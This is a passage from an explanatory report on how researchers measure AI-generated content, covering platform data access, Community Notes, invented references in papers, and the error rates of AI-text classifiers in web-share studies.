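Anyone can see the view count on most public videos, but only the platform can tell how many different people viewed them, how often users shared them in private messages, and whether several accounts belong to the same operator. X's login records, for example, might have helped explain how the Rybar tweets reached six apparently unconnected accounts.

Removals are also hard to study from outside the platforms, because a post that a platform took down can look the same as one that its author deleted. When Rijsbosch and colleagues rechecked the deepfakes they had collected two to four weeks earlier, three were gone from TikTok and one from Instagram.

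The deepfakes with view data had a median of 160,000 views and an average of 8 million. The average is so much higher because a few videos had enormous audiences. But the researchers found the posts through searches and recommendations, which tend to favour popular material, so a typical AI video probably gets far fewer views. To find out whether AI content spreads unusually well, the researchers would need to compare it with genuine videos from the same searches and from accounts of similar size.

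Platform totals are even harder to interpret. TikTok (2025) reported in November 2025 that it had helped to label more than 1.3 billion AI videos. By July 2026, the total had passed 3 billion items, according to C2PA (2026). If both totals count the same kind of item, the increase is about 7 million labels a day. TikTok didn't report how many items were uploaded over the same period or how many views the labelled ones received, so the totals don't show how common AI content is on the platform or how widely it is seen. TikTok was also testing a new invisible watermark when it published the first total, which may have increased the number of items it could label.

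The DSA requires platforms to file a "statement of reasons" in a public database when they remove or restrict content. Rijsbosch and colleagues found that 9.31% of Instagram's statements from January 2025 to September 2026 concerned synthetic media, and that Instagram had removed or demoted nearly all of that content. The 9.31% is a share of Instagram's moderation decisions, so it could rise because the platform took less action against spam. The database has no filter for labelling decisions, and only Instagram and X, of the four platforms, appear to use the tag for synthetic media.

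### Community Notes and fact-checks

X's Community Notes, which let users add corrections to misleading posts, are one of the few large public records that researchers can analyse without relying on a platform's own AI labels. A note appears publicly only after people with differing views rate it as helpful. *Characterizing AI-Generated Misinformation on Social Media* (Drolsbach, Demirel and Pröllochs, 2025) covers 82,076 posts that received such notes between January 2023 and January 2025. The researchers used a language model to find the notes that described the content as AI-generated, which identified 6,024 posts, or 7.33%.

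The AI posts were more likely to go viral than the other misleading posts, even though they tended to come from smaller accounts. They also seemed less believable and less harmful, but these ratings came from a language model. The researchers checked its ratings against human judgements. Chrysidis, Papadopoulos and Papadopoulos (2026), in *The Synthetic Media Shift*, similarly found that AI content was disproportionately viral in a collection of more than 150,000 posts with pictures or video. They attribute the spread mainly to passive engagement rather than discussion.

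The way posts enter the data could produce some of this pattern. A post gets a public note only if enough people see it and care about it. A fake from an account with 200 followers will usually go unnoticed unless it spreads widely, whereas a misleading post from a celebrity gets attention either way. If AI fakes come disproportionately from small accounts, the ones with notes will include an unusual number of viral posts, even if AI fakes on average spread no further than other misleading posts. Adjusting for follower counts among the posts with notes would not fully correct this, because the fakes that nobody noticed are missing from the data.

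The 7.33% also depends on what the note writers recognised. If a writer proved a picture false without mentioning AI, the method would normally count it as non-AI. A fake that fooled everyone would not be in the collection.

In December 2024, after that year's elections, Meta reported a much lower figure. It said that AI content about elections, politics and social topics made up less than 1% of the misinformation its fact-checking partners had rated during major election periods. This counts against the prediction of a flood of AI fakes, at least among the items that fact-checkers examined. Many people went further and took it as evidence that AI had played little part in the elections.

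The denominator was fact-checked misinformation, a small and unusual part of what people see on Facebook and Instagram. Fact-checkers choose which claims to examine, and they cannot rate items they never see. As Meta worded it, the numerator covered only certain topics while the denominator covered all rated misinformation, which lowers the percentage. The figure also counted items rather than views, so a fake seen by 20 million people counted the same as one seen by 20. It reflects the tools and habits of 2024, and Meta could not repeat the calculation for the United States today because it ended its fact-checking programme there in 2025.

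Meta's figure therefore does not contradict the 7.33% from X. The two percentages come from different platforms, cover different subjects and rely on different people to decide what to check. Neither measures the share of posts that AI made or the share of misinformation that people saw.

### Researchers' access under the Digital Services Act

Better figures would have to come from the platforms themselves. Article 40 of the DSA gives researchers two ways to request data from platforms with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU. Both require that the research concern systemic risks in the EU, and that the researchers be independent of commercial interests, disclose their funding and show that they can protect the data, some of which may identify users.

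The first route covers data that is public on the platform, such as posts and view counts. Academics and researchers at non-profit organisations can apply for it directly to the platform. The second route covers data that the public cannot see, which can include records of what the platform recommended and removed. Applicants must belong to a research organisation and publish their results free of charge. The regulator in the country where the platform has its EU base vets the application and, if it approves, requires the platform to provide the data. For Instagram, TikTok, X and YouTube, that country is Ireland. The second route opened only on 29 October 2025, when the Commission's detailed rules took effect.

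Access to public data has been uneven so far. Drolsbach and colleagues obtained reposts, likes and view counts for their 82,076 posts through X's research interface, but because of X's restrictions they could estimate the poster's political leaning for only 27,985 of them. Rijsbosch and colleagues extracted AI labels from the platforms' web pages and apps because research interfaces leave the labels out. In December 2025, the Commission fined X €120 million, partly for failing to give researchers proper access to public data.

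Researchers can therefore often get view counts through an official interface, but may have to scrape the labels separately. The second route could provide data missing from the labelling tests. For a random sample of uploads, a platform could report whether it found a C2PA record or a watermark, whether it showed a label, and how many different people saw the post before and after the label appeared. Researchers could then estimate how many people saw marked AI content while it had no label. The estimate would still miss files that had lost all their marks before upload.

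## Leftover phrases, tracking codes and invented references

Anyone with a full-text search engine can look for these traces without data from a platform or an AI company. The best-known trace is a chatbot's stock phrase, such as "As an AI language model", in a published paper. Unless the author is quoting a chatbot, the phrase is close to proof that somebody pasted in a chatbot's answer. Leaked instructions on propaganda sites and co-author lines in public code are similarly strong evidence of AI use in individual items.

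Leftover phrases, tracking codes and invented references are weak evidence of how much AI is used, because most AI use leaves none of them. Gray (2024), in *ChatGPT "contamination"*, put the number of papers caught by stock phrases at a few dozen. Gray estimated from shifts in vocabulary that AI had helped to write at least 60,000 of the papers published in 2023. If "a few dozen" means between 24 and 60, people had noticed a stock phrase in only one of every 1,000 to 2,500 AI-assisted papers.

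A researcher who knew how often leftover phrases survive could estimate the total number of AI-assisted papers. If 1 in 200 such papers keeps a telltale phrase and a search finds 50 of them, the total is about 50 × 200 = 10,000. But even with an exact count of 50, the total would be 5,000 if the true rate were 1 in 100, or 20,000 if it were 1 in 400.

The rate is hard to measure because it is low. Suppose the researcher collects 1,000 papers whose authors admit to using AI, and finds a leftover phrase in five of them. The true rate could plausibly be anything from about 1 in 610 to 1 in 86, which puts the total between roughly 4,300 and 31,000. Authors who admit to using AI may also edit more carefully than those who hide it. And the rate will fall as people learn which phrases to delete, so a drop in finds could reflect better editing rather than less AI use.

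### Tracking codes and Wikipedia markup

ChatGPT adds "utm_source=chatgpt.com" to many of its links, which lets website owners see where visitors came from. An author who pastes such a link into a reference list may leave the code on the end. Bienz, Pearson and Garcia de Gonzalo (2026), in *The Case of the Mysterious Citations*, reported that a Google Scholar search returned nearly 17,000 articles containing a link from ChatGPT. In their own sample of supercomputing conference papers, they found the code in one reference, in a paper whose authors had disclosed using AI only for grammar.

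The code shows that ChatGPT supplied a link, but not that it wrote any of the text. The reference in the supercomputing paper was to a real work, so the trace exposed only an incomplete disclosure. The 17,000 is also a rough figure. Gray gave up on Google Scholar for counting words in papers, partly because its match counts were inconsistent.

Text pasted from a chatbot into Wikipedia sometimes contains the chatbot's internal markup, such as a placeholder that its interface would have turned into a link to a source. People have no reason to type this markup themselves, so one instance is usually enough to identify pasted text. Volunteers remove the markup when they see it, so a search of current articles finds only what they have missed. Searching page histories would give a better count, since they keep earlier versions of every article that has not been deleted.

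Wikipedia's guidance also warns that language models make up references, and it makes the editor who adds the text responsible for checking, according to Notabilias' *Footnotes that point to nothing* (2026). Researchers have studied invented references far more than the other traces.

### Telling an invented reference from a mistake

A language model without a search tool writes a reference by predicting what one would look like. *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* (2026) describes an early test in which Walters and Wilder asked two OpenAI models for short literature reviews on 42 topics, then looked up all 636 references. GPT-3.5 made up 55% of its references and GPT-4 made up 18%.

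Invented references can be convincing. *The growing problem of hallucinated citations* (Naddaf and Quill, 2026), a feature in *Nature*, examines one on mental health treatment. The person named as first author is a real researcher in the field, and the listed co-authors have published with her. The volume and page numbers are plausible. The DOI, the permanent identifier that publishers assign to a paper, begins like others from the same journal but doesn't link to anything.

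People also misspell names and get dates wrong, so an audit needs a rule for separating inventions from errors. Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe (2026), in *HalluCitation Matters*, examined 17,842 papers from three computational linguistics conferences, ACL, NAACL and EMNLP, over two years:

1. Software extracted about 740,000 references and selected those that appeared to cite papers in the field's main archive or on arXiv, a large preprint server.
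2. It compared each title with databases of real papers and flagged the reference if no real title was at least 90% similar. For a title of 80 characters, this allows eight wrong characters, so most typing errors pass.
3. The researchers looked up the flagged references by hand. They classed a reference as invented if they could find no such work, or if they found a similar one but at least two key details, such as the authors and the page numbers, matched no reliable source.

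The software flagged 2,950 papers, but the researchers confirmed an invented reference in only 295 of them. Many of the other flags arose because software misread the PDF. Relying on the automatic count would have overstated the number of affected papers tenfold. Flags were more reliable in papers that had several of them. The researchers confirmed an invented reference in 61% of the papers with four flagged references, but in only 5% of those with one.

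Some invented references get past a title search. *Testing Our Foundations* (2026), an audit of computing education research, confirmed 30 invented references in 14 papers. One of these references had the title and venue of a real paper but listed prominent researchers who had not written it.

An invented reference is weaker proof of AI use than a chatbot phrase. Tay (2025), in *Why Ghost References Still Haunt Us in 2025*, points out that references to non-existent works circulated before language models. An author may also have copied one from somebody else. Even when AI is responsible, the author may not have asked it for sources. A psychologist told Retraction Watch (2026), a site that tracks problems in published research, that AI tools had added false references while she was refining drafts. She had stored her real sources in a reference manager.

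### How many there are

The best-known medical audit, by Maxim Topaz and colleagues at Columbia University, appeared in *The Lancet* in May 2026. CIDRAP's *Review uncovers rising rate of fake references in published biomedical papers* (2026) describes how their software looked up the record for each reference's identifier and compared it with the reference. If they didn't match, the software searched four databases for the claimed title. It classed a reference as fabricated if no database contained the title, and as an error if the work existed under another identifier. Among 97.1 million references, the team found 4,046 fabricated references in 2,810 papers. The software's precision was 91%, so about 360 of the 4,046 are probably genuine.

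The detection company GPTZero found 100 invented references in 53 papers from NeurIPS 2025, a leading machine learning conference. According to *Compound Deception in Elite Peer Review* (2026), each of those papers had passed three to five reviewers.

| Collection | Papers with at least one invented reference | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Biomedical papers in PubMed Central's open-access collection | 1 in 2,828 in 2023, 1 in 458 in 2025, 1 in 277 in early 2026 | Topaz and colleagues, reported by CIDRAP |
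| ACL, NAACL and EMNLP | 20 (0.28%) in 2024, 275 (2.59%) in 2025 | Sakai and colleagues |
| NeurIPS 2025 | 53 of 4,841 (1.1%) | *Compound Deception in Elite Peer Review* |
| Publications from five large publishers, 2025 | At least 65 of about 4,000 (1.6%) | Naddaf and Quill |

The last row comes from *Nature*'s news team, which screened a random sample of publications with a commercial tool and then checked the 100 most suspicious by hand. The team found at least one reference to a work that did not seem to exist in 65 of them, while 22 were fine and 13 were unclear. If the rate across the whole sample holds for the roughly seven million scholarly publications of 2025, more than 110,000 of them contain an invalid reference. The team did not check a few hundred other publications that the tool had flagged, so the true rate in the sample is probably higher.

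*LLM hallucinations in the wild* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives the largest estimate, based on a search for the titles of 111 million references from arXiv, bioRxiv, SSRN and PubMed Central. It treats the share of titles that couldn't be found in papers from before ChatGPT as the normal rate of errors and database gaps, and attributes the later excess to AI. This method doesn't identify which individual references were invented. By August 2025 the excess was 0.27% of references in PubMed Central and 1.91% in SSRN, a collection of mostly social science preprints. The paper estimates that there were 146,932 invented references in 2025, assuming the trend continued to the end of the year.

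Zhao and colleagues estimate that PubMed Central gained 8,140 invented references in August 2025 alone, twice what Topaz's team found in more than three years of the archive's open-access papers. Some of the gap comes from differences in what the teams could detect. Practical Neurology notes that Topaz's team excluded references without PubMed identifiers from their *Lancet* audit and never measured how many invented references their software missed. Zhao and colleagues included references without identifiers, but anything else that made titles harder to find after 2022 would also inflate their estimate.

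The *Lancet* figure is therefore best treated as a minimum. *Nature*'s hand-checked rate for 2025 is about seven times higher, although it covers all subjects. The upward trend is more reliable than either total, because Topaz's team applied the same method to every year and the method's omissions probably changed less than tenfold. The team could not establish the cause. Besides AI, it mentioned paper mills (businesses that sell fraudulent papers) and changes in indexing as possible contributors. Zhao and colleagues have better evidence that AI is a major cause, because they found that invented references were more common in fields and papers whose wording suggested heavier AI use.

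Invented references may soon become rarer. Queen and Zou (2026), in *The shelf life of LLM findings*, repeated the Walters and Wilder test and found that recent models rarely made up references, though some still did. The title of *Biomedical Reference Generation Remains Unreliable across 26 Large Language Models* (2026) indicates that the problem persists in medicine. If models do improve, each invented reference will correspond to more AI-assisted papers, and a researcher who keeps using the old ratio will conclude that AI use has fallen. Newer models may still cite real works that don't support the claim, which is much harder to detect.

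### Damage that others can copy

A leftover chatbot phrase does little harm to anyone who relies on a paper's findings, but an invented reference is itself harmful because it sends readers to evidence that doesn't exist. Audits of invented references also have a measured rate from before ChatGPT to compare with, which most counts of AI content lack.

The damage varies widely. Naddaf and Quill describe a dental paper that cited a garbled version of a preprint by the computer scientist Guillaume Cabanac. A co-author said that ChatGPT had suggested the reference and that the error did not affect the conclusions, and the journal issued a correction. In a paper on urinary surgery, by contrast, 18 of the 30 references that Topaz's team checked were fabricated. Topaz said in a press release that the findings directly affect patients, because doctors follow guidelines that rest on published evidence.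 Harm by this route is plausible, but Topaz's team did not trace any guideline or treatment to a fabricated reference.

Researchers can trace invented references from preprints into published papers. Zhao and colleagues examined the published versions of 2,241 bioRxiv preprints that had unmatched references, and estimated that 85.3% of the invented references were still there. Topaz told ThePrint that 98.4% of the papers his team flagged remained uncorrected.

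Other authors then copy the invented references. Sakai and colleagues found a Google Scholar entry for a non-existent paper on attacking language models, which more than one real paper had cited. Tay discusses another non-existent work that has 43 citations in Google Scholar. The later authors may never have used AI, so a count of invented references mixes AI's errors with human copies of them.

Copying can also hide an invented reference from an audit. Zhao and colleagues accepted a title as real if Google Scholar consistently showed several papers citing it. This rule avoids flagging obscure, genuine works, but it could also accept the invented references that have spread furthest.

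### Estimating what two traces both miss

Ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by catching some, marking and releasing them, and counting how many marked fish turn up in a second catch. This method, called capture-recapture, can also estimate the number of AI-assisted papers if two traces are independent, meaning that an AI-assisted paper with one trace is no more or less likely to have the other.

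Suppose a search finds 500 papers with a chatbot phrase and 400 with a tracking code, and 20 of these have both. Of the papers with a code, 5% also have a phrase. If the traces are independent, phrases must appear in 5% of all AI-assisted papers, so the total is

N = (500 × 400) / 20 = 10,000

The two searches together found 880 different papers, leaving 9,120 with neither trace. The researcher no longer needs to know in advance how often a phrase survives, a requirement that was the weak point of the earlier calculation.

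But the traces are probably not independent. Suppose again that there are 10,000 AI-assisted papers, but 9,000 were edited to remove every trace and the other 1,000 were edited carelessly. Half of the carelessly edited papers keep a phrase and 40% keep a code. The searches again find 500 and 400 papers, but now 200 have both, so the formula gives 1,000. This estimate counts only the carelessly edited papers and misses the other 9,000.

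Data suggest that carelessness clusters in some manuscripts and among some authors. Zhao and colleagues found that manuscripts rejected by arXiv's moderators had invented references at 4.5 times the rate of accepted ones, although moderators don't systematically check reference lists. Authors who cited non-existent works had also published 27% to 73% fewer papers before 2023 than comparable authors, depending on the collection of papers.

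The formula can also give too high a total when few papers contain both tracking codes and leftover phrases. This can happen because some people use ChatGPT only to find sources, which would leave the codes, and others use it only to write, which would leave the phrases. Researchers can reduce both problems by making separate estimates for each field and level of experience, but every group will still contain careful and careless authors.

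## Classifiers and the share of AI text on the web

A classifier uses only a text's wording, so it can flag AI writing even when the author has deleted every chatbot phrase and tracking code. Researchers have run classifiers on large samples of web pages, and their estimates of the AI share range from 10% to about 50%. Much of that range comes from differences in what the studies counted, such as all existing pages or only new articles. But two studies ran the same open classifier on pages from the same archive, and their estimates for English pages still differ by a factor of three. The classifier's known errors explain only part of that gap.

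### How a classifier learns

Some classifiers need no training examples. Binoculars, a well-known open one, divides a text's perplexity, which measures how improbable its words are under a language model, by a similar measure of how improbable a second model's predictions are under the first. A low ratio suggests that AI wrote the text. Methods based on perplexity can mistake famous human documents for AI text. *Technical Report on the Pangram AI-Generated Text Classifier* (Emi and Spero, 2024) gives the example of the Declaration of Independence, which is very predictable to language models because it was in their training data.

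Emi and Spero's company, Pangram, trains its classifier on examples instead:

1. They gathered about 28 million documents that people had written in 2021 or earlier.
2. For some of these, they had a language model write a matching text. They might ask it for a title for a human essay, and then for an essay with that title. They call the result a synthetic mirror. Because both texts cover the same subject, the classifier has to learn differences in style rather than in topic.
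3. They trained a first version and ran it on the rest of the human documents. The ones it wrongly flagged are called hard negatives. They added these to the training set, with new mirrors, and trained again.

The third step exists because most pairs are easy to tell apart, and beyond a certain point more random examples did not improve accuracy. Hard negatives mainly help with the kinds of writing that the human collection covers. When Emi and Spero left all email out of the training data, the classifier wrongly flagged 0.8% of the emails from Enron, the collapsed energy company. After they trained it on most of those emails, it made no errors on 1,000 others. An error rate measured on one kind of text may therefore not hold for another.

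A two-way verdict of "human" or "AI" does not suit a text that a person wrote and a chatbot then revised. Such revision is common. An OpenAI study found that about two-thirds of writing requests to ChatGPT ask it to change the user's own text. In *EditLens*, Thai, Emi and colleagues (2025) had language models edit human texts under 303 different instructions, from fixing mistakes to rewriting, and measured how much each result differed from the original. They then trained a classifier to predict the amount of change using only the edited version, on a scale from 0 (human) to 1 (fully AI). It distinguished human text from text with any AI involvement with 94.0% accuracy, compared with 80.7% for Pangram's earlier two-way classifier, and sorted texts into human, AI-edited and AI-generated with 90.2% accuracy.

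Researchers have to choose where on that scale text starts to count as AI. *AI Writers Have a Consistent Stylometric Footprint, but AI Editors Do Not* (2026) treats scores from 0.16 to 0.63 as edited and anything higher as AI-generated. Lightly edited text mostly scores below any such cutoff. In tests reported in *SnapJudge* (2026), an open version of EditLens flagged 65% of passages after major AI polishing but only 8% after the lightest polishing.

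Counting the middle category also increases false positives. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) tested two commercial classifiers, GPTZero and Pangram, on university application essays from before ChatGPT. Both rarely labeled these essays "AI". Also counting "mixed" verdicts and accepting less confident ones raised GPTZero's false positive rate about tenfold.

### Error rates in independent tests

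Jabarian and Imas (2025), in *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection*, tested three commercial classifiers and an open one on 1,992 human passages of six types, including news, novels and résumés, and on matching passages from four language models. Epoch AI, a research organisation, tested the June 2026 versions of the same commercial classifiers on passages of about 500 words. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* includes a test of Pangram's newest commercial model on web pages archived before 2022.

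| Test | Human texts wrongly flagged | AI texts missed |
|---|---|---|
| Jabarian and Imas, range across types of text | Pangram 0–0.8%, GPTZero 0–2.4%, Originality.ai 0–2.2%, open RoBERTa model 31–78% | Pangram 0–2%, GPTZero 0–7%, Originality.ai 0–4.5%, open RoBERTa model 0.5–51% |
| Epoch AI | Pangram 0 of 495, GPTZero 0 of 495, Originality.ai 19 of 495 | Pangram 0 of 297, GPTZero 2 of 297, Originality.ai 1 of 297 |
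| *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* | Pangram 4: 2 of 20,100. Pangram's open model: 1,593 of the same 20,100 | Not measured on these pages |

The best commercial classifiers are much better than their 2023 reputation suggests. The first row somewhat overstates their accuracy, because Jabarian and Imas chose the best cut-off for each classifier and type of text after seeing the results. With a single cut-off of 0.5, Originality.ai missed 37% of the passages from Claude Opus 4, while Pangram missed 2%. Epoch AI's zeros are also imprecise, since a classifier with a true false positive rate of 0.6% would still have about a 5% chance of making no errors on 495 passages. The AI passages in Epoch AI's row came from plain prompts, and editing generally makes AI text harder to detect.

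Short texts are still difficult to classify. On passages under 50 words in Jabarian and Imas's test, Pangram wrongly flagged up to 2.5% of human texts and missed 22% of Claude Opus 4's news items, although the rates suggest there were only nine such items. Open classifiers do much worse. *How Short Is Too Short?* (2026) set a cut-off at which Binoculars would flag 5% of 200-token human passages, and the same cut-off flagged 29% of 10-token human passages. None of the three open methods in that test caught 80% of AI text at any length up to 200 tokens, so on tweets like the Rybar ones, a classifier would be little more useful than a watermark.

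A detector's accuracy can depend on the language of the text. Pangram's open model caught 72% of AI texts on a large English benchmark but 36% on a multilingual one. The commercial Pangram 4 caught 71% of the same multilingual texts, so many of the texts the open model missed were detectable. Results can be far worse in languages with few speakers online. *Unchecked or Falsely Accused?* (2026) found that one public detector flagged 81.4% of human passages in Kazakh and ranked human text as more AI-like than AI text. Two models that the researchers trained on Kazakh still wrongly flagged 7.6% and 9.9% of human passages at their default settings.

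The best-known criticism of classifiers, made in 2023, is that they mistake non-native speakers' writing for AI text. *Computational Approaches to Understanding Large Language Model Impact on Writing* (2025) recounts that seven detectors wrongly flagged more than half of a set of English-test essays by non-native speakers, but made almost no errors on essays by American eighth-graders. The non-native writers used a narrower range of words, which made their text more predictable. Emi and Spero later ran Pangram on the same 91 essays, and it flagged none. It flagged 0.09% of 5,600 essays by students at Asian universities. These are the company's own figures, but they show that the bias is not inherent in classifiers.

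Newer independent evidence is mixed because it covers different tools. In *Style as a Confound*, Park, Jeong and Kim (2026) ran 13 open detectors on academic manuscripts that non-native speakers wrote before ChatGPT. The false positive rate was 0.0% for Binoculars, 25% for Fast-DetectGPT and 100% for the crudest method. A detector that flags every manuscript probably has an unsuitable cut-off rather than a bias against a group, and the study had no manuscripts by native speakers for comparison. The researchers also tested a version of each manuscript that a native speaker had professionally edited. Editing raised Fast-DetectGPT's false positive rate to 32% but lowered another detector's from 17% to 8%. One of the three researchers works for the editing company that supplied the manuscripts, and they tested no commercial classifiers.

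*The Misclassification of Autistic Writing as AI-Generated* (2026) notes that Turnitin, which sells detection software to universities, found a significant difference for non-native writers only in texts under 300 words. It also mentions anecdotal reports of detectors mistaking autistic people's writing for AI. Pangram (2026) says version 3.3 of its classifier makes fewer errors on non-native English, but it also observed slightly more false positives on human text put through Google Translate, which is a problem for any count that includes machine-translated pages.

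### From the flagged share to the true share

The correction for watermark detectors also works for classifiers. The flagged share q consists of the AI pages that the classifier catches, p × TPR, and the human pages that it wrongly flags, (1 − p) × FPR, where TPR and FPR are its true and false positive rates. Solving for p, the true AI share, gives

p = (q − FPR) / (TPR − FPR)

If a classifier flags 10% of pages, with a false positive rate of 1% and a true positive rate of 90%, the corrected estimate of the AI share is (0.10 − 0.01) / (0.90 − 0.01), or about 10.1%. The correction is small because the number of human pages wrongly flagged nearly equals the number of AI pages missed.

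As with watermarks, false flags outnumber correct ones when AI pages are rare enough. If 0.5% of 100,000 pages are AI-made, the same classifier flags 450 of the 500 AI pages and 995 of the 99,500 human ones. Only 31% of the flagged pages are then AI-made.

The formula can still recover the true 0.5%, but only if the researcher knows the false positive rate almost exactly. A researcher who believed it was 1.4% instead of 1% would estimate the AI share at 0.05%, a tenth of the real figure. The same mistake in the first example would change the estimate from 10.1% to only 9.7%. Classifiers are therefore much better at measuring common AI use than rare AI use.

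A corrected share also can't settle whether any one text was written by AI. In October 2026, days after the Caine Prize for African Writing chose its winner, the organisers put the winning story under review because a commercial detector had flagged nearly all of it as AI-generated. The author denies using AI. Judging that flag would require knowing how often the detector is wrong about literary fiction by African writers, which the tests above don't measure.

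*The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* shows that a detector can wrongly flag human text more often on the web than on a benchmark. The researchers set the open Pangram model's cut-off so that it would flag 1% of human benchmark texts in English. On web pages from before 2022, when almost nothing on the web was AI-made, it flagged 4.5% of English-only pages and 28.5% of pages that mixed English with another language. The errors clustered on particular websites, which suggests that page templates caused many of them. The researchers then used the error rates measured on the pre-2022 pages, broken down by language, length and type of site, instead of assuming 1%.

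They also ran Binoculars on the English pages. The two classifiers work differently, and their errors on human pages were almost unrelated. Both classifiers flagged the same 5,278 of 1.77 million pages from before 2022, close to the 5,422 expected if their errors were independent. A page that both flag is therefore much more likely to be AI-made than a page that only one flags.

The true positive rate is harder to measure, because nobody has a large set of web pages known to be AI-made. The researchers relied on benchmarks, some of which contain text from 2023 models. This uncertainty about the true positive rate matters most outside English. If a classifier flags 10% of pages, with a false positive rate of 1% and a true positive rate of 36%, the true share is about 26%.

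### Comparing the counts

The Pew Research Center study *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?* (Bestvater, Smith and colleagues, 2026) sampled pages from Common Crawl. *The Impact of AI-Generated Text on the Internet* (Dolezal, Alam and colleagues, 2026) used the Internet Archive, which also saves copies of web pages. Graphite, a marketing firm that helps clients appear in search results, published *AI Now Writes as Many Online Articles as Humans*.

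| Study | Sample | Share of what? | What counts as AI? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pew | 490,000 English pages, 2021–2026 | All pages in the July 2026 snapshot | Score of 0.2 or more on Pangram's open model | 10% |
| Pew, dated pages | The 10–15% of pages with a publication date | Those published since ChatGPT | The same | 35% |
| *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* | 5.1 million pages in all languages, 2019–2026 | All pages in August 2026 with at least 500 characters of main text | AI-generated or AI-edited, after correction for errors | 24%, or 32.8% of English-only pages |
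| Dolezal and colleagues | English pages, August 2022 to May 2025 | Pages new to the Internet Archive each month | "AI-generated" or "AI-assisted" on Pangram v3 | About 35% by mid-2025 |
| Graphite | 55,400 English articles and listicles | New articles each quarter, to March 2026 | Mostly AI, average of three classifiers | About 50% |

Pew's 10% figure is for a snapshot that includes pages from long before ChatGPT. It is consistent with the 35% figure for new pages if about a quarter of the snapshot was new. If 26% of pages were new and 35% of those were flagged, and 1% of the rest were falsely flagged, about 10% of all pages would be flagged. But Pew cautions that pages with a publication date are not a random sample of the web, so the 35% may not apply to new pages without a date.

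The match between Pew's 35% and Dolezal and colleagues' 35% is partly a coincidence. Pew's figure covers all pages dated between December 2022 and July 2026, while Dolezal and colleagues' figure covers pages that were new in mid-2025. If AI use was growing throughout, a share that includes pages from 2023 should be lower than the share among the newest pages.

Graphite has the highest figure even though its definition is the strictest, counting an article as AI only if more than half of it is AI-made or AI-assisted. This is probably because it sampled only articles and listicles with a date and a technical label marking them as articles, formats that companies produce in bulk to attract search traffic. The sample would exclude pages such as a shop's opening hours or a club's membership page.

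Classifier errors hardly affect Graphite's result. Graphite found false positive rates of 1.4% to 1.8% on articles dated before ChatGPT, and the classifiers missed at most 5% of articles from any of three recent models. Correcting for both errors lowers the estimated AI share in early 2026 from 49.9% to about 49.6%. Some of the older articles counted as false positives may actually contain AI text, because Graphite took them from a March 2026 snapshot and their owners could have rewritten them with AI since the original date. That could help explain why Pangram flagged 1.8% of them, while a newer version of Pangram flagged only 0.01% of pages that Common Crawl had saved before 2022.

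Pew's 10% is harder to reconcile with the 32.8% that *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* reports for English pages. Pew did not correct for AI pages that its classifier missed. With a false positive rate of 1% and a true positive rate of 72%, its corrected share would be about 13%. The other study also excluded pages with little text, which were 42% of the pages Common Crawl had saved. If Pew's sample contained the same proportion of these pages and the classifier flagged none of them, the corrected share among the rest would be about 22%.

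That leaves a gap of around 11 percentage points. The studies used different cut-offs. Pew also ran the classifier on each page's full text, while the other study extracted the main text first, so menus and footers may have hidden some AI writing in Pew's sample. Pew's figure is probably too low for pages with substantial text, but the 32.8% figure could also be quite inaccurate because it depends heavily on a true positive rate from benchmarks.

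The studies also report different trends, though both can be true. Graphite's estimate of the AI share of new articles has stayed near 50% since early 2025, which Axios' *AI hasn't overtaken human writers online* presented as AI writing levelling off. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* found that the AI share of all pages grew by 4.6 percentage points a year from early 2023 to early 2025, and by 8.1 points a year after that. If half of all new articles are AI-made, the AI share of the whole web keeps rising as new pages accumulate. The AI share of other kinds of pages may also be catching up with that of articles.

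None of these figures measures how many people read AI text. Graphite suspects that AI articles get less traffic than human-written ones but did not check. AI text made up 11.6% of pages on the most heavily linked sites, such as Wikimedia and the Internet Archive, and 27.5% on the least linked, which include small businesses and personal sites. Pew found about 10% on .com pages and 1% on .edu and .gov pages. If heavily linked sites also get more visitors, the AI share of what people read is smaller than the AI share of pages.

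### Accuracy and variety

Dolezal and colleagues also tested how the growth of AI text had affected the web, and surveyed 853 people in the United States about what effects they believed it had. For each month, they measured the AI share of new pages and several qualities of the text, then checked whether those qualities correlated with the AI share.

| Belief | People who agreed | Evidence from web pages |
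|---|---|---|
| False information is becoming more common | 75.1% | No significant link (correlation −0.19) |
| Individual writing styles are disappearing | 83.0% | No significant link (0.24) |
| The range of ideas is shrinking | 60.9% | Supported (0.47) |
| Online writing is becoming artificially cheerful | 72.0% | Supported (0.56) |

The researchers measured accuracy by using a language model to extract factual claims from the pages and paying 50 people to check them. They measured the range of ideas by comparing the pages' meanings. AI pages were 33% more similar to one another than human pages were, and they scored about twice as high for positive sentiment.

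The public may therefore be wrong about accuracy, but the evidence is weak. With 33 monthly samples, a correlation must exceed roughly 0.34 in either direction to be significant, so the study could easily have missed a moderate effect. Survey respondents were also asked about the false information they encounter, and they find pages through search engines and social media rather than by random sampling. A few false but popular pages could justify their answer without changing the average.

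The correlations in the positive findings are weak evidence that AI caused the changes, because the AI share rose through almost the whole period and would correlate with anything else that changed steadily after 2022. The direct comparison between AI and human pages is stronger evidence, but companies may use AI mostly for marketing, which is cheerful and repetitive whether a person or an AI writes it. Researchers could separate the effect of AI from the effect of page type by comparing AI and human pages of the same type.

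### New models and changing human writing

A classifier's error rates can change after its release. Ren, Raghavan and Garg (2026), in *Hitting a Moving Target*, found that Pangram identified only 34% of GPT-5.4 texts as AI-written after that model came out, though it was nearly perfect on older models. Pangram says that version 3.3, from May 2026, is better at detecting GPT-5.4 and later models, and Epoch AI found that it caught all 99 GPT-5.5 passages that Epoch had generated with plain prompts. The tasks also differed, since Ren and colleagues had models rewrite existing texts, mainly scientific abstracts, while Epoch AI asked for new pieces on a given topic.

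A gap like this can distort a trend even if it lasts only a few months. Suppose AI writes 30% of new pages throughout a year, and a classifier catches 99% of them. If half of the AI pages then come from a model whose text the classifier catches only 34% of the time, the flagged share falls from about 30% to 20%, and AI use appears to drop by a third. Researchers can guard against this by testing the classifier on each new model, as Graphite did with three models, and by rerunning old samples through updated classifiers.

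Human writing also changes, which can inflate estimates of AI use. Ren and colleagues took a word-based method for estimating the AI share of a corpus, trained it on scientific abstracts from 2010, and applied it to abstracts from 2020. Scientists' writing had changed enough over the decade that the method attributed 15.1% of the sentences to AI, when the true figure was close to zero.

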